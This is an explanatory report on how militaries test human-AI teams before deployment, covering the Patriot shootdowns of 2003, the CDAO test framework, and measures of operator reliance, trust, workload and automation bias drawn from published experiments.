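# Testing military human-AI teams before deployment: simulation, red teaming, sandboxes and field trials

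## What is tested when people and AI work together

A human-AI team is a group of people and at least one AI system working together on a task. Under the 2024 test framework of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the people and the system must pursue the same goal, both act on the situation, and coordinate their actions. Armed forces test such teams before relying on them in operations because a system that performs well alone can still fail when operators use it. Operators may trust it too much or too little, misread its display, or lose track of what it is doing. This testing is part of test and evaluation (T&E), the formal process of gathering and judging evidence on whether a military system works and is fit for use.

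These systems differ considerably. A target classifier marks objects in drone video as, say, a tank or a truck, and an analyst accepts or rejects each mark. A planning assistant proposes courses of action, such as which aircraft and weapon to send against which target, and a staff officer picks one or rewrites it. An uncrewed wingman is an aircraft that flies alongside a crewed fighter. The fighter's pilot gives it a task, and it flies the task by itself. The wingman easily meets the three conditions. Whether the classifier does is debatable, because marking a truck may not count as acting on the situation, though the mark affects where the analyst looks.

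Researchers have not settled such borderline cases either. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers and found that "human-AI team" covered five quite different kinds of team. In one paper, a person and a face-recognition system controlled entry to a building; in another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one kind to another. Testers should doubt it too, because good results with a classifier are weak evidence of how a team with an AI wingman will perform.

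### Why the AI's accuracy does not predict the team's

Developers can measure a classifier's accuracy with no operator in the room. They run it on images whose contents they know and count the right answers. The team's accuracy depends on two further numbers, both of which belong to the operator. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the operator wrongly overrules a share *o* of its right answers, and the operator corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The team is then right in

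*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of all cases, and it beats the AI alone only when (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *ao*. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the operator has to correct errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which he or she spoils right answers. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the factor is 19. So a better AI makes it harder for the operator to add anything, and it also supplies fewer errors to practise on.

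*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes how a research group gave people different tasks while keeping the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. To raise the score from 73% to 90%, the bird classifiers must have corrected more than six in ten of the AI's mistakes, while the review readers must have introduced more errors than they corrected. The AI's score alone was therefore not enough to predict how well people would do with it.

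To find out which of these outcomes is typical, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

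The average hides a split by who was stronger to begin with:

| Subset of results | Combination against the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People outperform the AI | +0.46 |
| AI outperforms people | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among set options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended content) | +0.19, not distinguishable from zero |

The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant even though the gain on creation tasks was not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore it. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help people judge the AI's advice, made no significant difference on average.

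It is unclear how far these findings apply to a command post. The participants included doctors, students and online pieceworkers, and results varied enormously between experiments. The analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, which probably excludes a fair amount of military work. The AI systems are old by now, but newer ones would not obviously improve the average, since the losses came where the AI was already the stronger partner. Comparing the team with the better of the two is also sometimes irrelevant. Where law or policy requires a person to make the decision, the AI cannot be used alone, and the tester mainly needs to know whether the crew does better with the tool than without it. Measuring the AI alone is still useful, because a team that does much worse than the AI suggests that the design is wasting some of what the AI can do.

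One possible cause is function allocation, the explicit division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and machines. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the sub-tasks in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, studied the division of labour by simulating a ground vehicle crossing a mined road network. A drone films the road ahead, a human or an AI judges whether the road is clear, and a human or an AI picks the route. In one arrangement the two split the footage by terrain; in another the AI overrode the human when it was markedly more confident. Changing the arrangement while holding the AI's technical performance constant significantly changed the results,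 which included travel time and mines hit. The mixed teams' results did not reliably fall between the all-human and all-AI results. However, the simulated humans followed programmed rules. In one arrangement, for example, the operator's readiness to accept the AI's judgement grew with each correct call and dropped after a mine strike. The results are a good reason to test the arrangement, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be with real engineers on a real road.

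### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented military failure of this sort involves an older kind of automation, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system. Patriot's automatic mode took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a missile defence system of the early 1970s. In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to their users.) Nine of the engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

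The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March local time. Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Register (2004), reporting on the British inquiry, linked the loss to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on their technology, and to a failure of the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a radar's challenge with a coded signal.

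After that, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that it could not fire. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the crews should prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, they fired once the launchers were ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

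A test of the software alone might have caught the false track, but it could not have revealed that an officer would give an order intended to ready the machine that would instead make it fire. Finding that problem requires a test with a real crew, the real command chain and some time pressure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found fault with Patriot's operating rules, displays and software as well as its identification equipment. The system's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, crews encountered nine missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With that many friendly aircraft, even a very small rate of misclassification will eventually make one a target. The Army had also trained its operators to trust the software.

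Their training had other gaps. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and that the Army never covered it in the crews' training.

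The Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, and its full report is classified. Hawley had been warning the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, so he is hardly a neutral source, but the Board's public summary is consistent with his account.

### Kinds of test and the questions they answer

Military testers traditionally divide their work into two formal stages, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF). Developmental testing runs alongside the engineering and checks the system against its specifications. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The other methods in the table can provide evidence for either stage.

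| Kind of test | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Engineers check the system during development | Does it meet its specifications, and where are its faults? |
| Operational test | Typical users carry out realistic missions against a realistic adversary | Can an ordinary unit do its job with this? |
| Experiment | Testers compare conditions that differ in one chosen respect | Does this display, this training or this AI cause the difference? |
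| Simulation | A model stands in for the battlefield, the equipment or the people | What happens in situations too rare, dangerous or expensive to stage? |
| Red teaming | An assigned group tries to make the system or its users fail | How could an opponent or bad luck break this team? |
| Sandbox | The system runs in an isolated computing environment | Does it work with realistic software and data, at no risk to operations? |
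| Field trial | Crews use live equipment on real terrain | Do the earlier results survive weather, distance and bad radio links? |

The categories overlap in practice. An experiment can take place inside a simulator, and a red team can turn up at a field trial.

Projects usually start with cheap, controlled tests and move towards expensive, realistic ones. For a target classifier, testing might start with a desktop experiment in which analysts judge recorded images with and without the AI's marks. Next comes a simulated mission with a whole crew, radio traffic and too little time. A red team then looks for inputs that fool the classifier or habits that mislead the crew. After that, the software is tested in a sandbox, then on a range with real drones, and finally in an operational test with an ordinary unit.

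The main argument for this order is money. A confusing symbol may take only an afternoon to redesign, but if testers first find it on the range, the program has also spent money on range time. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, calls for early tests of human-systems integration (fitting the technology to its users) and calibrated trust to avoid costly rework. Calibrated trust means reliance that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand.

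Relying only on the cheaper tests is risky, however. The National Academies' *HSI Processes and Measures of Human-AI Team Collaboration and Performance* (2022) describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests. In clinics in Thailand it proved unusable because of conditions there that its developers discovered only when they arrived. More laboratory testing on the same images would not have revealed those conditions.

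Testing can also move back to an earlier stage. Under the traditional Air Force procedure, a system that fails its operational test returns to developmental testing, and one that fails there returns to the engineers. A field trial can show that crews missed targets but not why, because the weather, the display, the training and the AI all varied at once. To find the cause, testers have to return to cheaper simulator or desk-based tests and change one thing at a time.

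AI makes retesting more frequent. The National Academies' Air Force study considers it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data, so developers will have to retrain and retest them repeatedly. It concludes that the old division of testing into two separate stages does not work for such systems. Retraining also affects the crew, because operators learn from experience where a classifier is reliable, and a new version may be wrong in different places. Rerunning the technical tests will not show whether the crew has noticed the change.

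Institutions resist returning to earlier stages of development. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley calls the usual defence procedure an "irreversible waterfall", which runs from detailed requirements through development and testing to field use. After 2003, the Army added oversight of Patriot firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had never trained for.

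## Choosing what could fail and how to measure it

Testers start from the function allocation. For the drone-video classifier, it might assign the software to search all the footage and discard clips it scores as empty. The analyst would then accept or reject each mark in the remaining clips and be responsible for any vehicle missing from the final report.

Authority and responsibility are mismatched in this allocation. The software has the authority to discard a clip, but the analyst is responsible if the clip had a tank in it. An analyst who expects to be blamed will want to look through the discarded clips. Suppose the software keeps 100 of 600 clips and the analyst needs 30 seconds to view each one. The planned work takes 50 minutes, and checking one in ten of the 500 discarded clips adds an unplanned 25 minutes. An analyst without time for this check is responsible for footage that no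 person has seen.

Patriot crews had a similar monitoring burden in automatic mode. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue that in both shootdowns of 2003 the crews had the ability and time to examine the tracks and halt the engagement. This judgement was made with hindsight, but if it is right, giving crews time to monitor does not guarantee that they will.

Testers can look for such problems before a product exists. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* proposes metrics for eight problems, including workload, badly timed interruptions and mismatches between authority and responsibility. Testers can calculate these metrics from a computer model of the work or from observations of people in a realistic simulator. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to require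 each program to include a written function allocation in its assurance case, the structured argument that a system is fit for use.

### From a task to a failure hypothesis

For every task in the allocation, testers can ask what happens if the AI's output is wrong, late or missing, or if the AI hands the task back to the operator. The first answers are usually too vague to test. For example, a test can't disprove "Analysts may trust the classifier too much", because almost any result would fit it. A usable hypothesis specifies the condition, the behaviour and a limit: "When the classifier marks a farm vehicle as a tank and the analyst has ten seconds to decide, analysts will accept the wrong mark more than one time in ten."

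Testers have to set the limit before the test, or they will be tempted to call whatever result they get acceptable. The limit should also depend on what happens after a mark is accepted. One wrong mark in ten may be tolerable if an accepted mark only sends a second drone to look, but intolerable if it leads to a strike.

ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, suggests three questions that can widen the list of hypotheses: is the tool useful, is it usable, and do operators use it appropriately? It also advises testers to measure what drives mission success, even where speed and precision are easier to measure. This advice is specialist opinion, not an experimental finding, but it is sensible, because a classifier that marks images in a tenth of a second does not help an analyst who then needs a minute to check each mark.

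Choosing which conditions to test is probably the hardest part. According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot testing before the 2003 war included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, but many of the friendly aircraft over Iraq had features that none of the test aircraft had. Another hundred ordinary trajectories might not have helped. Testers would have come much closer to the Tornado case if they had started from a hypothesis about a friendly aircraft that fails to answer the identification signal.

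### The thirteen concepts of the CDAO framework

CDAO (2024) published four test frameworks for AI, covering the model, human systems integration, integration of the model with the rest of the system, and operational testing. The human systems integration framework gives testers 13 concepts to examine, arranged by the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of decision-making in combat. The failures in the table are illustrative examples based on the drone-video classifier.

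| What the operator must do | Concept | A failure to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | The analyst expects the classifier to work at night as it does by day |
| | Boundary awareness | The analyst does not know that the training images contained no snow |
| | Situational awareness | The analyst loses track of a convoy while checking marks |
| | Information quality: objectivity | Marks shown as 90% certain are right 70% of the time |
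| | Information quality: utility | The display gives the vehicle's type when the analyst needs its direction |
| | Information quality: interpretability | In a hurry, the analyst reads the symbol for "possible" as "confirmed" |
| | Explainable AI | A plausible explanation persuades the analyst to accept a wrong mark |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | The analyst accepts wrong marks or ignores right ones |
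| | Emergence | Two analysts each come to assume that the other is checking |
| | Workload | Marks arrive faster than the analyst can judge them |
| Act | Function allocation | Nobody has the job of checking discarded clips |
| | Usability | Accepting a mark takes one click and rejecting it takes six |
| | Training quality | The analyst has never practised with a wrong mark |

The grouping is a little arbitrary. Workload affects both what operators notice and what they decide, and function allocation comes near the end of the list even though testers need it first. Testers can still use the list to check that a test plan has not skipped something. For example, a plan that measures only trust will miss the six clicks.

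### Whether operators understand the system

A mental model is an operator's idea of how the system works. Under the framework, testers should find out what that idea is and how well it lets the operator predict the system's behaviour. A tester could show analysts 50 new images and ask them to predict, before they see the output, whether the classifier will get each one right. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, an analyst who predicts success every time will also score 80% without foreseeing any of its failures. Testers should therefore count separately how many of the failures each analyst foresaw.

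Boundary awareness is knowledge of where the system stops working. The framework's example is a classifier that always returns a best guess. Such a classifier has a fixed list of categories and divides its score among them. If the list contains only "tank" and "truck", it will label a combine harvester as one or the other, possibly with a high score. An analyst who does not know this may believe the object has been identified. Testers can check for this by mixing in objects that are not on the list and seeing whether analysts reject the labels.

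Explanations do not always solve such problems, though designers often hope they will. Razin and Alexander call it a myth that greater transparency automatically produces greater trust. They cite studies in which explanations confused operators or added to their workload, and others in which the mere existence of explanations reassured users, who did not examine them. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations made no significant difference to performance on average. According to the guidebook, CDAO knows of no off-the-shelf measure of explainability, so it wants testers to state their definition and measure how explanations affect decisions and mission performance. Asking analysts whether they liked an explanation would not measure those effects.

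### Reliance in 200 cases

Testers need to measure trust, which is a state of mind, separately from reliance, which is behaviour. Porter and Fealing (2022) point out in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that someone may rely on a system out of boredom or because the task is too strenuous to do alone, whether or not the system deserves trust.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions, each with a simple formula:

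overreliance = wrong AI answers the operator accepts ÷ all wrong AI answers

underreliance = right AI answers the operator rejects ÷ all right AI answers

Suppose analysts judge 200 images with two possible answers, "military" or "civilian", and the AI is right in 160 of them:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts accept | 150 | 24 | 174 |
| Analysts reject | 10 | 16 | 26 |
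| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Because there are only two possible answers, an analyst who rejects the wrong one chooses the right one. The team is therefore right in 150 + 16 = 166 cases, or 83%, against 80% for the AI alone. Underreliance is 10 ÷ 160, about 6%, and overreliance is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. Reporting only the team's accuracy would make the design look modestly successful, even though the analysts accepted most of the AI's errors. If the analysts are there to catch those errors, the design is mostly failing.

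The overall acceptance rate is even less informative. These analysts accepted 87% of the answers. If an analyst accepted 80% at random, the acceptance rate would match the AI's accuracy and might look like calibrated trust. But this analyst would accept 128 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and the team would be right in only 136 cases, or 68%. The team benefits when analysts accept right answers more often than wrong ones. The analysts in the table accepted 94% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 34 percentage points, compared with zero for the random analyst.

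Even the 60% may overstate how often analysts relied on the AI, because they may have accepted answers they would have reached on their own. Fog that confuses the classifier may also confuse the analyst. If analysts working without the AI would have got 20 of the same 40 images wrong, the AI's advice accounts for a net increase of only four errors. To separate the AI's influence from the analysts' own mistakes, testers can have a comparable group judge the images unaided, or ask analysts for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The second method is cheaper, but answering first may make analysts more sceptical of the AI than they would be on duty.

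The estimate is also imprecise. With 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for overreliance runs from about 45% to 74%. That interval assumes the judgements are independent, but several judgements by one analyst are not. A more accurate AI gives testers even fewer errors to count, which is one reason they plant some. They should also count errors by type, since mistaking a bus for a military truck may have far worse consequences than the reverse.

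When there are more than two possible answers, an analyst can reject the AI's wrong answer and still be wrong, for example by changing "tank" to "truck" when the object is a bus. Testers therefore have to count corrections separately from rejections.

### What a trust questionnaire can add

Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires for measuring trust in machines. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, has only nine statements. Users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Four statements concern understanding, such as whether the user knows the system's limitations, and five concern performance, such as whether it behaves consistently. The understanding score can be too high, because an analyst who wrongly believes that the classifier can recognise a harvester may sincerely report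 a full understanding of its limits.

Porter and Fealing, who also work at IDA, tested whether TOAST scores match what people do. They recruited 294 participants online to sort pictures of live cartridges and empty casings with a simulated AI called Helper, which was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Participants first chose, for each picture, whether to let Helper sort it or to sort it by hand. They then made the same choice for blocks of four pictures, with a penalty of between 1 and 100 points for errors.

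TOAST scores did respond to the system's quality, falling after the picture-by-picture stage among users of the poor Helper but not changing significantly among users of the good one. However, the scores at the end had practically no correlation (*r* = −0.03) with how sharply participants turned to manual sorting as the penalty rose. That is a narrow measure of reliance, and online workers playing for a 50-cent bonus face very different conditions from operators in a command post. TOAST may still be useful, but a tester who has only a good TOAST score has little idea whether operators will override the AI when a mistake would have serious consequences.

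Participants made about 15 decisions on average before their reliance on the AI stabilized, and for 12% it never did. The number of decisions will differ for other tasks, but testers who measure only the first few minutes may be recording how people explore a new tool rather than how they rely on it once they are used to it.

*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which looked at an older, widely used trust survey, warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily make it invalid. Testers therefore take a risk when they reword a questionnaire to suit their system, but general questions may mean little to someone operating a particular radar. Lee (2025) piloted questions written for a specific machine and task, such as dealing with a suspicious email. The added context made the questions easier to interpret, but some participants seem to have copied and pasted their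 responses, so the method needs a better trial before testers depend on it.

### Workload and situational awareness

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, operators rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the full version they also compare the six in pairs, which makes 15 comparisons, and say which of each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times an operator picks an item becomes its weight *w*, and with ratings *r* the score is

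workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) ÷ 15.

Many testers skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings.

The index is inexpensive and familiar, but it depends on memory. An analyst who had 55 quiet minutes and five frantic ones may give the hour a moderate score, even though all the mistakes came in those five minutes. There is also no agreed score above which performance breaks down. It is better to ask for ratings soon after a busy spell and compare them with something observable, such as the number of marks waiting for a decision. The framework calls for measurements in both normal and abnormal conditions, within safety limits. A very low score can also be a warning, because operators often become less engaged when AI takes over their tasks.

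Heavy workload also makes it harder to maintain situational awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task, and their situational awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

Testers can measure operators' situational awareness by checking what they know against the ground truth, meaning what was actually there. This works better than asking operators how aware they feel, because an analyst who doesn't know they missed a truck may report excellent awareness. In a simulator, testers can freeze the mission without warning, blank the screens and ask where the convoy is, which way it is heading and which drone is low on fuel. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

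Someone has to write good probe questions for every mission, and the freezes interrupt the work that the testers want to observe. Operators may also start memorising whatever the last question was about. Testers can instead ask questions over the radio, with the displays still on, and time the replies, but a slow reply may only mean that the operator was busy. The guidebook advises programs not to commit to measuring awareness beyond self-report unless they will fund it properly. That is realistic, but a program that decides it cannot afford the probes will have a gap in its evidence.

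A good situation awareness score is no substitute for a good mission result, because an analyst can know exactly where a convoy is and still choose the wrong response. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022) notes concerns that the concept may not fully capture the mental processes behind performance. Awareness scores are most useful for explaining a bad result, because they help to distinguish an operator who never saw a truck from one who saw it and misjudged it.

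### Behaviour that nobody specified

Emergent behaviour arises from interactions, so testers may miss it if they examine the AI and the operator separately. The second Patriot shootdown, for example, came from the combination of automatic mode, the crews' workaround and an officer's order.

CDAO has no off-the-shelf measure for emergence either. In its framework, CDAO tells programs to pay for free-play testing, in which the operators, the AI and the opposing side act without a script, and to follow up on anything unexpected. Testers cannot write a precise hypothesis for a behaviour they have not imagined, but they can record the commands, displays and radio traffic in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, then turn each surprise into a hypothesis for a controlled test. Free play without any surprises is only weak reassurance, particularly if the test lasted only an afternoon. Emergent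 behaviour may also increase after fielding, as AI systems begin to interact with one another.

### Reading the measures together

Surveys capture only what people are consciously aware of, so Razin and Alexander recommend combining them with behavioural and physiological measures. CDAO's suggested measures also include interviews. Combining measures is valuable because the same behaviour can have different causes.

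If the analysts who accepted 24 of 40 wrong answers have low trust scores and say in interviews that they had no time to check, the likely problem is workload, and more training about the classifier's faults will do little. If their trust scores are high and the interviews show that they took "90% confidence" to mean that the classifier had been right 90% of the time in such terrain, the likely problem is the display or the training. Interviews can mislead, since people are good at inventing sensible reasons for what they did. Testers can ask about particular decisions while replaying the recording, which at least makes the events harder to misremember.

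### Who should sit at the console

All these measures depend on who takes part. Under the framework, testers should assess training on representative users and avoid using engineers, contractors or "golden" crews of hand-picked experts. Engineers know where the software fails because they built it. A hand-picked crew may have had months of practice and can work around a confusing display that an ordinary crew could not.

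The effect on the results can be large. Suppose a golden crew judged the same 200 images, wrongly rejected only 4 of the AI's 160 right answers and caught 32 of its 40 errors. The team would be right in 188 cases, or 94%, and overreliance would be 20% instead of 60%. The software would be identical, so a commander who fielded it because of that result would be disappointed by its performance with ordinary crews.

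US law defines operational testing in terms of use in combat by "typical military users", but a developmental test may use whoever is available. Early in testing, experts can find faults quickly, and their results can indicate what the team might achieve with much better training. To estimate how an ordinary unit will perform, testers need people with the normal training and experience, including some who are not very good at the job.

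## Testing whether operators catch the AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. An analyst who reports a combine harvester as a tank because the classifier marked it as one has made an error of commission. If the classifier leaves a real tank unmarked and the analyst passes over it, that is an error of omission. Professionals make such errors too. In NASA flight-deck experiments, crews followed wrong cues from an electronic checklist, according to Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*

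A good classifier makes few mistakes, so testers insert wrong AI outputs on purpose to look for automation bias.

### How the experiment works

For errors of commission, the usual experiment has four steps:

1. The operator examines a case and records a judgement before seeing the AI's.
2. The screen shows the AI's advice, which the testers have made right or wrong at random.
3. The operator keeps the first answer or changes it.
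4. The testers compare what operators did after right advice with what they did after wrong advice.

With two possible answers, each trial falls into one of four groups:

| First answer | AI's advice | If the operator changes the answer | If the operator keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The advice misled the operator | The operator caught the AI's error |
| Wrong | Right | The advice corrected the operator | The operator wasted good advice |
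| Right | Right | The operator spoiled a right answer unprompted | Nothing to learn about reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | The operator found the right answer despite the advice | Both were wrong, perhaps for the same reason |

Testers learn most from trials where the operator and the AI disagree. They plant the AI's errors on randomly chosen images because a real classifier's mistakes cluster on difficult images, where operators would often go wrong anyway. Randomising separates the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the image, but it also produces some silly mistakes that the real system would never make. A good compromise is to copy the planted errors from the system's recorded failures and show other operators the same images with correct advice.

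The experiment also needs comparison groups. Some operators should get a second look without any advice, since people sometimes change their minds unprompted. Others can receive the same advice under a human analyst's name, to show whether operators defer to AI specifically or to any advice. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study that varied the source this way. Researchers from the university and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real, with guidance that supposedly came from either people or AI.

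Testing for errors of omission requires a different set-up, because any advice on the screen prompts a second look. Testers can remove the AI's mark from a vehicle in a long stream of footage and see whether the analyst still reports it.

### Random advice on whether to strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice from a robot. The participants were 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

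| | Undergraduates | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identification right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed it after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed it after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the strike decision after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. The adults tested online changed their identification 67.9% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed by text.

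These are large effects, but the conditions encouraged participants to defer to the robot. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. They were also unsure of themselves, with an average initial confidence of about 55 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Someone who is unsure and believes that a partner is better at the task has good reason to defer. Participants also could not look at the symbol again, whereas an analyst can often zoom in on a truck. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not set out to model military target identification.

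The loss of accuracy over a whole session was also only roughly half the drop in the table, because the robot agreed in half the trials and almost nobody changed an answer in those. The experiment is best read as a warning about the first hours with an unfamiliar system, when operators have seen too few outcomes to judge it.

Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Testers should therefore plant errors in both directions and report the results separately, because an average could hide that a crew resists false reports of tanks but readily dismisses real tanks.

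### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment that varied the advice and the difficulty of the task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten trials with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst. Participants were told either that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still going through it.

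Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. Several things affected how often they followed an AI:

- **Difficulty.** They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder trials. The harder trials always came last and differed in more than the time limit, so this is not a clean measure of time pressure.
- **Skill.** People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time, and those with perfect practice scores 18% of the time.
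- **Stated testing.** People with perfect practice scores changed about 20% of their answers for an AI with extensive testing and 16% for one still in testing.
- **Knowledge of AI.** The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the last result to beginners' overconfidence, in which people come to trust AI before they know enough to doubt it. This is plausible, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The system's designers want participants to drop a wrong answer when given good advice.

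The practice scores make the results even harder to interpret. Participants averaged 2.65 right out of five, or 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The testers had randomised whether the advice was right, so people who were guessing lost nothing on average by following it. A more useful measure is the share of changes that were for the better. Among people with low practice scores, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps than the switching rate is, although people who know a lot about AI probably differ in other ways too.

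### Whether military participants behave differently

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians.

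These percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, but overreliance, as defined earlier, counts only trials where it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, which gave rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets still did much better, but both rates are about twice the percentages given above.

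Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, was more common than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a reasonable concern because, by their account, the crew of USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification from their combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

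But the 44% is probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer to match it, and they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. The 236 cadets each had five easier trials, four-ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The analysis has 516, which suggests that few were excluded. Around half of those would have carried correct advice, and cadets kept their answer in 229 of them. Since cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, most of these "rejections" were probably by cadets who already had the right answer.

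It is also unclear whether military training explains the cadets' resistance to bad advice. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, and they took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI tools. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but they acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused it. The cadets were also volunteers from an introductory course and had little of a serving officer's experience.

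The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to what the survey told them about testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time for an adviser with extensive testing, human or AI, and 4.6% of the time for one still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for civilians. The extra weight was misplaced in this experiment because the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, although giving more weight to a tested system is sensible in general. Program managers should be careful about telling crews that a system has "passed testing" if the tests did not cover the conditions the crews will face.

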